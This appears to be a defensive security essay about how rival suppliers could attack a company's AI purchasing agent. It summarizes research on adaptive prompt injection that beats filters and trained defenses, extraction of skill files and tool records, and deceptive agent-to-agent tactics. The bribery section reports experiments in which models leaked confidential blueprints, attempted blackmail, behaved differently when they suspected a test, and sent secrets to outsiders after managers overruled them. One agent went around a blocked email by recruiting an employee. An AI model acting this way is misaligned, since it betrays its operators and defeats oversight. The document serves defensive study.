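The formula overstates the risk when some situations are much harder to attack than others. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success within 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Suppose half of all agents can't be fooled and attempts against the other half succeed 6% of the time. The average success rate is still 3%, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts against a randomly chosen agent succeeds is only 48%, because every attempt against the first half fails.

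Assuming a constant success rate per attempt understates the risk when the attacker learns from its failures. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. At a constant rate, that would have risen to 26% by 320 attempts, but the measured figure was 34%, so the attacking agents were evidently improving.

Many companies use the same few models, so the supplier can also rent the one it thinks the purchasing agent uses and practice on it in private. In the reruns of Gray Swan's attacks, at least half of those that had once worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again. So a manufacturer that sees a single suspicious email may be seeing the supplier's five-hundredth attempt. The rented copy won't have the same system prompt and tools, though, so some of what the supplier learns won't carry over.

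### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, and operators can put a filter in front of it to catch them. Both defenses perform much better in tests with a fixed list of attacks than in tests where the attacker adapts to the defense.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks tuned to each one. Against most of the defenses, more than 90% of these attacks succeeded. Some of the 12 were designed to stop users from misusing a model, but the results for prompt injection were similar.

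One of the trained models, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of the attacks on a standard list, but the tuned attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues explain that training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist those attacks and little else. Earlier research on image recognition found that training gave real protection only when the attacks kept improving during training.

Three of the four filters tested let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office policies. A filter strict enough to catch them would also stop a lot of ordinary business mail, including genuine requests from suppliers that the purchasing agent follow their ordering procedures.

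Labeling outside text, which Reddy and Gujral recommend after EchoLeak, did no better. Nasr and colleagues tested a related method called Spotlighting, which uses markers to show the model which text to trust. Their adaptive attack got past it more than 95% of the time, compared with about 1% for the standard attacks.

These attackers had advantages that a supplier might lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score after each try. But human participants with limited information also beat every defense they faced. Together, they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

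Later research has mostly confirmed the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defenses on a small model and found that the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a new training method, reports an adaptive attack that made no progress in most tests. The paper does not count this as a success for the method, because the attack had received no feedback to learn from.

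The most hopeful result comes from *CoER* (2026), which trained a small model against an attacker that improved alongside it. Even when the attacker kept training against the finished model, the attacker never succeeded in more than 0.6% of cases. This supports Nasr and colleagues' explanation, but the result covers only one kind of attacker, and a rival could use another.

Gemini 4 Argon's results also suggest that models themselves have become more resistant. When Kurakin and colleagues used weaker models as attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted almost all of their attacks within 150 attempts. Attacks succeeded more often only when the attacker was as capable as Gemini 4 Argon, because it was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a step the task required. A model's resistance therefore declines as rivals get access to better models, and a test result may be too optimistic a few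 months later.

The danger may be smaller than that experiment suggests, for two reasons. The researchers had switched off Google's outside filters, and the attacks had harmless goals, so a model that would refuse to do harm had no reason to refuse. The second reason hardly applies to the purchasing agent, since entering a budget figure in a supplier's form also looks harmless. In a smaller test with the filters on, a weaker attacker succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

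Filters can also make an agent less useful. One called MELON runs the model twice, the second time without the user's request, and blocks any tool call that appears both times, because the call must have come from the text the agent read. Nasr and colleagues got past it 95% of the time once their attacker knew how it worked. In tests reported in *MINE* (2026), MELON stopped most attacks, but only by discarding text the model needed, and the model then answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly on one test. An operator comparing filters should ask how many attacks get through and how much legitimate work the agent still completes.

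A filter that misses many attacks is still worth having if someone acts on its alarms. Suppose each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the filter catches half of the failed attempts, and the manufacturer stops dealing with any supplier it catches. A supplier that keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught then has a success chance of

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5) ≈ 6%

Without the filter, 50 attempts would give the supplier a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A supplier that is caught can also lose the contract, which raises its expected penalty. The calculation fails if the supplier can return under another name or has already practiced on its own copy of the model. Because filters sometimes flag harmless emails, a person should read the flagged email before the company drops a supplier over it.

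For the purchasing agent, the manufacturer should choose a model that has done well against adaptive attackers, leave the provider's filters on, and send the filters' alarms to someone who will read them. These measures will stop careless attackers and make careful ones work harder. Kurakin and colleagues advise against relying on the model's resistance alone. Because the secret is worth $125,000 to a supplier, the manufacturer should also design the system to protect it even when the model is fooled.

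## Answering rivals who pose as customers or send their own agents

A rival that can't turn the purchasing agent against its company can still question the agent, because answering suppliers is part of its job. The rival may pose as a customer or a new supplier, or send its own agent to negotiate.

### Copying an agent's instructions

Companies often keep an agent's know-how in skill files. Each file contains written instructions for one kind of task, and the agent loads it when needed. The purchasing agent might have one that explains how to compare bids, which concessions to ask for and when to walk away. A supplier that read it would know the manufacturer's negotiating plan.

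In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an outsider can get such a file by asking for it. They rewrote each of ten basic requests in 12 ways. Some versions claimed an educational purpose, described a hypothetical case or had someone play an administrator. Some also included worked examples or asked the model to reason step by step. They sent each of the 120 prompts up to three times to an agent running on each of five models, and counted a success if any reply contained the complete file.

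Plain requests with no pretext succeeded 48% of the time on average, ranging from 0% with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 90% with GPT-5. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised the average to 72%. DeepSeek's 0% is misleading because its replies still paraphrased much of the file. An AI judge scored them 0.69 on a scale where 1 means everything leaked.

The target was a popular public file, so the models had little reason to treat it as secret. A confidentiality instruction at the top of the file cut the success rate of plain requests from 48% to 18%. Repeating the instruction at the end didn't help further (22%). A longer instruction that also barred summaries, translations and exceptions for people claiming special authority prevented any complete copies, but the replies still revealed much of the content.

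The researchers also had a model screen incoming requests. It caught all 120 attacks and passed all 120 harmless requests, but nobody had adapted the attacks to get past it, and filters usually do much worse against adapted attacks.

Filters on the agent's replies have to catch reworded text as well as exact copies. When the researchers asked for the file in Chinese or in different words, exact copies almost disappeared, but the judge still scored the replies between 0.85 and 0.96. The paper reports that its own filter, which checks both wording and meaning, let nearly all of these replies through, while a filter that checks only for exact copies stopped nearly all of them. This is the opposite of what one would expect, so the paper may have switched the two sets of figures, and a company shouldn't choose a filter based on them.

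A company should write its system prompts and skill files assuming that a patient outsider will eventually read them. The purchasing agent's prompt and skill files should therefore leave out the ceiling, the bidders' names and the walk-away point.

### Rebuilding the records behind a tool

An outsider can also copy the documents an agent consults. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent ten tools, one of which gave access to 200 records. Their simulated outsider could ask 200 questions and saw only the agent's final answers.

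The attack begins with ordinary requests for help, worded to match the target tool's description so that the agent won't use a similar tool instead. Software then builds each new question around names, identifiers and other specifics from the previous answer. It uses specifics because agents tend to shorten a question before they search. A detailed description of symptoms may become "headache", which brings up the same records every time, while a specific name is more likely to be kept and lead to new ones.

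Across six collections, the attack recovered an average of 74% of the records. It recovered 66% when the outsider had no descriptions of the agent's other tools. The best earlier method, adapted to this setting, recovered 47% and 42%, respectively.

| Records | Recovered with no defense | With a system prompt telling the agent to reject extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 82% | 58% |
| Marketing emails | 59% | 42% |
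| Legal | 74% | 63% |

The system prompt was the strongest general defense that Zang and colleagues tested. Blocking words such as "copy" and "repeat" barely helped, since the attack works without them. A model that checked each question for signs of extraction did better but couldn't stop the attack, because each question looks harmless on its own.

The questions as a group do look unusual. Real customers return to the same few subjects, while the attack keeps moving to new records. On the medical collection, 200 medical exam questions recovered 41% of the records, and 1,000 recovered only 53%. An operator can count how many different records each outsider has received and have someone investigate when the number is unusually high.

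Counting won't protect a small collection. The manufacturer has only five bids, and one careless answer could reveal them all. But the attack never recovered records that the user had no permission to see, so the tool itself should check who is asking. When a supplier asks about bids, the tool should return only that supplier's bid. Many tools have no such check. Zang and colleagues examined 4,626 tools and found that 56% had no permissions of their own.

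### Copying the model itself

A rival that asks an agent enough questions can copy the agent's abilities as well as its documents. It can copy the abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based the accusation on network addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders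 can't check it.

In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and Anthropic now names seven, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts a campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba at 151 million exchanges. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

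China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the US accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

If Anthropic's figures are right, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, a number a busy customer might also reach. A limit on each account would therefore have missed much of the copying. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns by comparing accounts. Many sent nearly identical prompts about the same narrow skill, and in DeepSeek's case they also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Banning accounts one at a time achieved little, because the resellers that supplied them replaced each banned account with a new one.

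Few companies face copying on this scale, but any company that sells access to a specialized agent can compare its customers in the same way. The manufacturer has an easier task, because it can require a person to approve each new supplier before its agent answers questions.

According to ClawBeat, Anthropic says some of the accused companies fed their own users' conversations into Claude. If so, a secret in an agent's context could reach a company that the agent's operator has never dealt with.

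### What agents tell other agents

A counterparty agent is better placed to get information than a stranger who only asks questions, because the operator wants a deal with it and a deal requires sharing some information.

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested how well agents decide what to share. An assistant with access to a user's emails, calendar and financial records had to plan a trip, buy a home or arrange insurance by talking to a service provider's agent. The researchers invented 12 users and wrote 864 attacks. In 611, the provider's agent asked for private information and gave a plausible reason. In the other 253, it tried to get the assistant to do something harmful, such as cancel an appointment or buy services the user didn't want.

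Across the models tested in all three areas, privacy attacks succeeded 64% of the time on average and other attacks 33%. In the travel tests, which covered seven models, GPT-5 leaked in 88.5% of privacy attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in only 4% of attacks but leaked private information in 56%. An operator that tests only for tool misuse will therefore miss much of the danger.

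The models that leaked least also tended to complete less of the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 83% of the required parts of the travel plans, while GPT-5 completed 97%. But Sonnet 4 completed 95% and leaked far less than GPT-5.

The assistants had most trouble with information that the provider needed only in general terms. A real estate agent may need to know that a buyer wants a guest room, but not that her parents visit every month from Vancouver. In cases like this, Sonnet 4 revealed the private details in over 90% of the insurance and real estate attacks. Even when the information had nothing to do with the task, Sonnet 4 revealed it in 58% of the insurance attacks and 72% of the real estate attacks.

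Gomaa and colleagues tested models from 2025 and no defenses. They also used GPT-5 to judge all the results, including its own. Still, the results suggest that an operator shouldn't let the agent decide how much detail to give. The manufacturer can decide in advance that its purchasing agent may tell a supplier the part's dimensions, the quantity and the delivery month. The supplier doesn't need the design of the finished product or the production schedule that determines the delivery month.

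### Extra questions and false descriptions

Standard methods for agents to communicate give rivals more openings. Google introduced one, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in 2025. It lets one company's agent pass a task to another company's agent and exchange several messages with it before the task is complete.

Later that year, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack called agent session smuggling. In the first demonstration, a financial assistant asked a research agent for information. Before answering, the research agent asked questions of its own, and the assistant replied with its conversation history, its system prompt and descriptions of its tools. In the second, the research agent got the assistant to buy shares that the user hadn't asked for. The user would normally see only the final answer, not the messages in between.

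Unit 42 demonstrated the attack with agents it had built, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. The attack relied on the assistant treating the other agent as trusted and answering whatever it asked, not on a flaw in the protocol. Unit 42 recommended asking a person to confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel, verifying the other agent's identity, and checking that the conversation stays on the original task. The purchasing agent could stay on task by ending a session when a supplier's agent asks about anything other than the order.

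A rival can also influence which agent gets the task. Under A2A, each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do, and a model may read these cards to choose among agents. Researchers at the security company Trustwave showed in 2025 that an agent with an exaggerated card could attract every task, along with the data that came with it. A digital signature on the card proves who wrote it but not that the description is true. The manufacturer should therefore choose its suppliers' agents from an approved list rather than let a model choose them by their descriptions.

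### An opponent trained only for profit

A counterparty agent can also do damage by bargaining well. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built an opponent whose only goal was to make money from the agent it faced. They gave it neither a list of attacks nor a judge to identify manipulative messages.

The opponent was GPT-5.2, and the researchers improved its prompt without changing the model. In each of five rounds, software wrote variations of the prompt, played each against the target agent and kept the four that earned the most. The researchers then compared the improved opponent with the original over 20 games against each of six target models.

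One of their four games resembles the purchasing agent's work. A seller with a cost of $40 bargains with a buyer who values the item at $80, so a deal creates $40 for the two to share. If the opponent makes a profit of more than $40, the target would have done better to walk away.

| Target model | Opponent's average profit at first | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $29.10 | $60.26 |
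| Qwen3-32B | $25.65 | $48.75 |
| GLM-4.6 | $24.80 | $45.25 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $24.55 | $48.50 |
| Kimi-K2 | $19.68 | $40.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | $17.85 | $36.75 |

The opponent discovered many familiar bargaining tactics, such as opening with extreme prices, inventing deadlines and competing offers, and repeatedly asking for the lowest price the target would accept. The paper stresses that such messages can look harmless to a security filter. But several of its examples are plain prompt injection, in which the opponent posed as an official or as the system running the test and told the target to accept. Some of these tactics may work less well outside the laboratory, because an agent that is buying parts might not believe it was in a test.

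Wang, Politi and colleagues then tried a simple defense. They showed each target model its worst games, had it write a short list of lessons, and added the list to its prompt. In a game about dividing $100, where each side has costs of $30, the targets had been losing between $2.40 and $25 on average. With the lessons, they gained between $1.55 and $9.30.

That is a large improvement, but an even split would have given each side $20. The targets also faced the same opponent that had produced the lessons. The researchers say early tests against newly improved opponents went well in most cases, though some targets needed more rounds of training.

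Ordinary software could have prevented the worst of these results without teaching the agents anything. If the software blocks sales below cost, a seller's agent won't lose money, whatever the buyer's agent tells it.

### Separating the talker from the limit

The manufacturer can use the same idea to protect its ceiling, which is worth up to $125,000 to the supplier. It can split the negotiation between an agent that talks to suppliers and a small program that stores the ceiling.

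The talking agent's context holds the specification, quantity and delivery month, but not the $95 ceiling or the other bids, so a supplier can question the agent for hours without getting either from it. When a supplier makes an offer, the program compares the price with the ceiling and returns "accept" or "refuse". The program isn't an AI model and reads no messages, so nobody can persuade it or plant instructions in it.

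This protection fails if the talking agent can query the program at any time. A supplier could then get the agent to try one price after another and report the answers. The program should accept prices only from offers the supplier has formally submitted, and should keep its own count of them.

A fixed message format blocks other ways to manipulate the program. If the supplier's agent can send only a price, a quantity, a delivery date and warranty terms, it can't send a false deadline or a fake compliance notice. It can still open with an extreme price, but that won't influence the program. The format also limits what the manufacturer's side can reveal, since a reply of "refuse" has no tone. The program should take the same time to send every answer so that the supplier can't learn anything from delays.

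Bargaining through a form is less flexible. A supplier might offer a lower price in exchange for larger boxes or a later delivery, but the form may have no field for that. The manufacturer can send such proposals to an employee, or let the talking agent discuss them before the two sides begin to exchange prices.

### What "accept" and "refuse" give away

Even one-word answers leak information. Suppose the supplier knows only that the ceiling is somewhere between $0 and $100, and can ask about any price without committing itself. It asks about $50, the middle of the range. If the answer is "accept", the ceiling is in the upper half, so it asks about $75, and so on. Each answer halves the range. After n questions, a range of width R has shrunk to

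R / 2ⁿ

For a $100 range and seven questions, this is 100 / 128, or about $0.78.

| Question | Price | Answer | The ceiling lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | Accept | $50.00 and $100.00 |
| 2 | $75.00 | Accept | $75.00 and $100.00 |
| 3 | $87.50 | Accept | $87.50 and $100.00 |
| 4 | $93.75 | Accept | $93.75 and $100.00 |
| 5 | $96.88 | Refuse | $93.75 and $96.88 |
| 6 | $95.31 | Refuse | $93.75 and $95.31 |
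| 7 | $94.53 | Accept | $94.53 and $95.31 |

A supplier with a cost of $70 can ignore ceilings below that. It can search from $70 to $100 and get within a dollar of the ceiling in five questions.

Making every offer binding would not stop the supplier from finding the program's ceiling. The supplier's first question would then oblige it to sell at $50, which is $20 below its cost, but it could instead start at $100 and lower its price by $1 at a time until the program accepts at $95. After six offers, it would have found the ceiling and taken the whole $25 that the two sides could have shared.

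Binding offers therefore need a limit on their number. Suppose the supplier thinks that every ceiling between $70 and $100 is equally likely. If it may make n offers, it earns most on average by spacing them evenly across that range, and its expected profit per part is

$15 × n / (n + 1)

It expects $7.50 with one offer, but would expect the full $15, the average gap between its cost and the ceiling, with unlimited offers.

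| Offers allowed | The supplier's best offers | Price paid when the ceiling is $95 | Chance that no offer is low enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $85 | $85.00 | 50% |
| 2 | $90, $80 | $90.00 | 33% |
| 3 | $92.50, $85, $77.50 | $92.50 | 25% |
| 9 | $97, $94 and so on down to $73 | $94.00 | 10% |

A strict limit lowers the price but also prevents some deals that would have suited both sides. The manufacturer can be strict because it has five suppliers. It can ask each of them for one binding price by the same deadline and answer none of them until all the offers are in. The suppliers then must worry about being undercut, and the limit matters only if every offer is above it.

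The program could instead refuse any price that doesn't beat the best competing bid, but its answers would then reveal that bid rather than the ceiling.

The limit also has to apply to each company, not to each session or account. Otherwise the supplier can register under three names and make three times as many offers. The supplier can also continue its search on the next order if the ceiling stays the same, so the manufacturer should count earlier offers for the same part toward the limit.

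These measures depend on knowing who is on the other side. An employee can confirm a new supplier through contact details the manufacturer found independently, and the supplier's agent can then sign its messages with a digital key registered to that company. This exposes false customers and makes the limits enforceable, but a real company with a valid key can still be dishonest, like the supplier in the example that wants the design file.

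### Negotiating inside a sealed processor

Sometimes the two sides can't make a deal without revealing a secret. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to show it to the buyer, who can't judge its value otherwise. But after seeing it, the buyer has no need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. The manufacturer would face the same problem if it wanted to license part of its design to another company.

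*NDAI Agreements* (2025), an economics paper by Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, proposes that an inventor and a buyer each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and the two negotiate. If they agree, the system releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise it deletes everything, and the buyer learns nothing it could use.

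Before the agents enter, each company needs to know what program the processor will run. In a step called attestation, the processor produces a signed statement identifying the program. Both companies then check that statement against the code they approved.

Suppose an idea would earn the buyer $1 million, but the inventor, working alone, could earn only $400,000 from it. Without protection, the inventor keeps the idea secret and no one earns the other $600,000. In the sealed environment, the inventor can safely reveal it. If they divide the extra $600,000 evenly, the buyer pays $700,000 and keeps $300,000.

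The paper's main result is that such an environment can remove the disclosure problem completely if the idea is worth less than a limit that depends on how secure the environment is. Above that limit, a buyer would gain by breaching the environment. The inventor should then reveal only part of the idea, which is still better for both sides than revealing nothing. The paper also finds that when agents make mistakes, capping what the buyer's agent may spend and setting a minimum price for the seller's agent preserve most of the benefit.

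Those safeguards matter because a seal doesn't stop one agent from manipulating the other. Everything the profit-seeking opponent did to its targets would work equally well inside a sealed processor. The seal only keeps the results there until both sides agree to release them.

Nor does it hide what the result itself reveals. Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier enter their limits, $95 and $70, into a sealed program that sets the price halfway between them. The price is $82.50. The supplier knows its own figure, so it can work out the other one:

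2 × $82.50 − $70 = $95

It now knows the ceiling for the next order. It could also have entered a false cost of $90 and received $92.50. For a single price, sealed bids with one offer each give better protection, and they need no special hardware.

In 2025, academic teams also published several attacks that break into sealed machines using a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM used parts costing about $50 to defeat protections on Intel and AMD processors. TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to attack newer machines. It extracted the secret keys used for attestation, which would let an attacker forge the signed statement and pass off an unsealed machine as a sealed one.

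These attacks require physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD don't claim that their products protect against them. Who runs the machine therefore matters as much as which processor it uses. If the supplier runs it, the supplier has plenty of time to open the machine. A cloud company with no stake in the deal is safer, though a rival could still bribe one of its technicians. The manufacturer could reasonably use such a machine to discuss a license, but it should withhold the parts of the design that would do it serious harm if they leaked.

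## Guarding against bribes and appeals to change sides

A supplier that can't trick the purchasing agent or get secrets out of it by asking questions may try to win it over. Unlike planted text, a bribe comes openly from the supplier and gives the agent a reason to help.

### What a rival can offer an agent

An AI agent has no bank account and nothing to buy for itself. Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues, in *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, offered eleven agents a $5 payment card as a personal gift. Seven refused, one stalled and three gave the money to charity. The study was light-hearted, the sum was tiny, and nobody asked the agents to betray anyone in return. Still, it suggests that operators should worry more about other kinds of offers than about personal gifts.

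A rival has other things to offer:

- A benefit to the agent's task. The supplier offers a lower price in return for the other bids, so betraying the manufacturer looks like good purchasing.
- An appeal to a goal the agent holds, whether from its system prompt or its training. If the system prompt tells the agent to promote green manufacturing, the supplier can argue that sharing the design file would cut waste.
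- A promise or threat about the agent's own future. The supplier claims that the manufacturer is about to replace the agent, and offers to keep it running.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the duty of loyalty that human agents owe in law, which includes passing all benefits of their actions to the principal, the person or company they act for. An employee who pockets a bribe clearly breaks this rule, but an AI purchasing agent that trades bids for a discount seems to obey it. This kind of bribe is harder to recognize because the manufacturer the agent buys for gets the whole discount.

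The paper also considers a shopping agent whose provider has secretly instructed it to favor certain sellers. A rival could pay the provider for such an instruction without ever contacting the agent. An operator that rents a ready-made purchasing agent should therefore ask whether the provider takes money from suppliers.

### A discount in return for the other bids

Suppose the supplier offers $1 off each of the 10,000 parts if the agent shows it the other four bids. If the agent is scored only on price, accepting improves its score by $10,000. But suppose the disclosure costs the manufacturer $60,000, mostly because the supplier now knows how high it can bid on the next order. The manufacturer then loses $50,000 overall.

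The agent doesn't have to misunderstand anything for this to happen. Its score leaves out a cost, so it can pursue the score faithfully and still harm the company. Let B be the benefit to the task, D the cost of the disclosure, and w the share of that cost that counts in the agent's score. Accepting raises the score when

B > wD

but it helps the company only when B > D. The table shows how the choice of w changes the price of a bribe, assuming that the supplier gains the same $60,000 that the manufacturer loses.

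| Share of the cost that counts in the score | Discount above which the agent gains by accepting | Supplier's gain after paying that discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $0.60 a part | $54,000 |
| 50% | $3 a part | $30,000 |
| All of it | $6 a part | Nothing |

The $1 offer stops working once the score includes more than a sixth of the cost. But the manufacturer has to estimate that cost in advance, and if it guesses $8,000, an agent that counts the full amount will still accept.

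The discount may also be false. A supplier that planned to charge $88 can quote $89 and then take off a dollar, so the bribe costs it nothing. It can also withdraw the offer after seeing the bids. The manufacturer can't take the information back, so an agent shouldn't treat a promised discount as equal to money saved.

In practice, a language model may never calculate a score. The "score" could be the measure a developer used in training, or just an instruction in the system prompt to get the lowest price. Either can push the agent toward the same trade.

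### Lessons from bribed supervisors

Economists have studied a similar problem in human organizations. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyzes a company with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner can't observe the worker's effort and relies on the supervisor's reports. In one example, a production engineer checks a sample of the worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty.

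If the owner can see every payment, a fixed salary is enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. It is no longer enough once the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Every fault the engineer leaves out of a report raises the worker's pay, and the two can share the gain. In the extreme case, the reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire the engineer.

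A bribe can therefore succeed when the person who pays it gains more than the person who takes it loses. If keeping faults hidden is worth $100 to the worker and costs the engineer $30 in lost rewards and expected punishment, any secret payment between $30 and $100 leaves both better off. In the purchasing example, seeing the bids is worth $60,000 to the supplier, and an agent scored only on price loses nothing by showing them. Any discount worth less than $60,000 benefits both.

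The purchasing agent's bribe appears openly in the contract as a lower price, whereas the supervisor in Tirole's model has to hide the bribe. Only the agent's disclosure to the supplier is hidden. An auditor who looks for unexplained income will therefore find none, and should instead check what the agent sent the supplier before the price fell.

Some remedies for bribed supervisors apply to agents better than others. One is to make the supervisor bear the consequences. Tirole found that secret deals cost the owner nothing if the supervisor is indifferent to risk and takes on all the gains and losses. An agent can't pay for a loss, but the operator can count losses from disclosure in the agent's score, as in the last row of the table.

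Another remedy is to keep relationships short, since people who deal with each other for years find it easier to honor secret bargains. Tirole thought this helped explain why organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. The equivalent for an AI agent is to start each negotiation with no memory of the last one. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) gives this idea some support. It studied AI agents that were supposed to check each other's work but had begun to waive a rule together. Their memory kept the collusion going after the incentive that produced it was gone, and often part of that memory was enough.

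Those agents were colluding with each other rather than with an outside briber, but the result suggests that an operator who suspects a side deal should clear the agent's notes as well as remove the incentive. The manufacturer can keep past prices and delivery records in an ordinary database and delete the agent's notes on its conversations with suppliers.

Tirole also predicted that organizations would run on impersonal rules, which give supervisors less discretion that they could be bribed to misuse. This remedy applies best to AI agents. A rule that no supplier may see another's bid, whatever the supplier offers, leaves the agent nothing to bargain with, and ordinary software can enforce it.

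Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) showed that paying supervisors to refuse bribes creates an incentive for extortion, and they recommended making information harder to falsify. Similarly, an operator that scores its agent on how many attempted bribes it reports might get false accusations against honest suppliers. Complete records of the agent's messages are a better safeguard because a person can check them.

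Punishment, which deters many people, has no clear equivalent for an agent. A threat to replace it could even make matters worse.

### Anthropic's corporate espionage experiment

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would leak secrets to a rival when the models' goals conflicted with their company's plans. Each model played an agent that monitored a fictional company's email. The agent could read everything and send messages without approval, and it had access to a military contractor's confidential blueprints.

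In the main version, the system prompt gave the model the goal of serving American interests. The model then learned from company emails that a new executive was moving the business against this goal. Someone claiming to represent a rival that shared the goal asked for the blueprints. Self-preservation couldn't explain a leak, because the emails made clear that nobody would shut the model down or restrict it, and that a leak wouldn't increase its influence at the company.

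The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each of 16 models, and every model leaked at least some of the time.

| Share of runs with a leak | Models |
|---|---|
| 99–100% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 |
| 73–88% | Claude Opus 3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B |
| 37–57% | Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 Preview, Grok 3 Beta, Llama 4 Maverick |
| 4–19% | Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o |

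In the control condition, the models had no assigned goal, no conflict with the company and no threat to their future. Only Llama 4 Maverick leaked, once in 100 runs. A bare request for secrets almost never worked, so the conflict must have caused nearly all the leaks in the main version.

The rival offered the models nothing, so this was an appeal to a goal rather than a bribe. The models also had no proof that the email was genuine. A real rival could claim to share an agent's goal even if it didn't.

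The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals, arranged in opposing pairs. All eight led to some leaks, at rates from 2% for a goal of putting ethical principles first to 84% for one about individual autonomy. The models often recognized that they were breaking the rules. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, reasoned that national security justified violating the company's confidentiality.

Another variant added a threat to replace the model. Opus 4 leaked in 96% of these runs, compared with 57% under the goal conflict alone. Adding an explicit ban on disclosing confidential information to anyone outside the company reduced the rate only to 75%. A manufacturer that relied on such an instruction would have had little protection from this model.

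Anthropic gave several reasons not to read these rates as forecasts. The researchers deliberately left the models with a choice between causing harm and failing at their goal, while a real agent could usually raise an objection or find another way. They also placed the important facts close together, which may have prompted the models to use them. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real use.

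The models may also have suspected a test. In a related experiment on blackmail, the researchers told Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was in a test. This suggests that tests can understate the danger, although a model's stated belief may not drive its behavior.

### What has changed since 2025

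Newer models have replaced all 16 models tested, and developers have changed their training methods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports training experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

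A good score on a well-known test may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a supplier's offer. An operator should ask the developer for results on scenarios not used in training.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, in that research and in the system cards for later Claude models. It also cites an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Some of the good behavior evidently depended on recognizing the test, but 7% is far below the rates of most models in 2025.

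Models may still leak secrets despite progress on blackmail. Lynch and colleagues tested for leaks in a new scenario, in which an agent at an AI company finds evidence that a published safety result is misleading. Its managers review the concern and tell it to drop the matter. In 20 runs per model, Claude Opus 4.7 disclosed confidential information to outsiders three times, six other models did so once each, and six never did.

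The models leaked in 9 of 260 runs, or about 3.5%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figures, because the scenario was different and no rival asked for anything. Twenty runs are also too few to show that a model won't leak, since even with no leaks in 20, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 went further. When software blocked its email to outside auditors, it turned to a hesitant junior employee. It gave her the evidence, told her how outsiders were relying on the false result, and helped her write a harmless-looking question to post in a channel that other companies could read. The count above wouldn't include this as a leak, because a person sent the message.

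In another scenario, GPT-5.5 found signs of fraud on a company founder's laptop. In some runs it helped hide the fraud, and in another it sent private information to a lawyer and warned investors, even though the founder had told it to stop.

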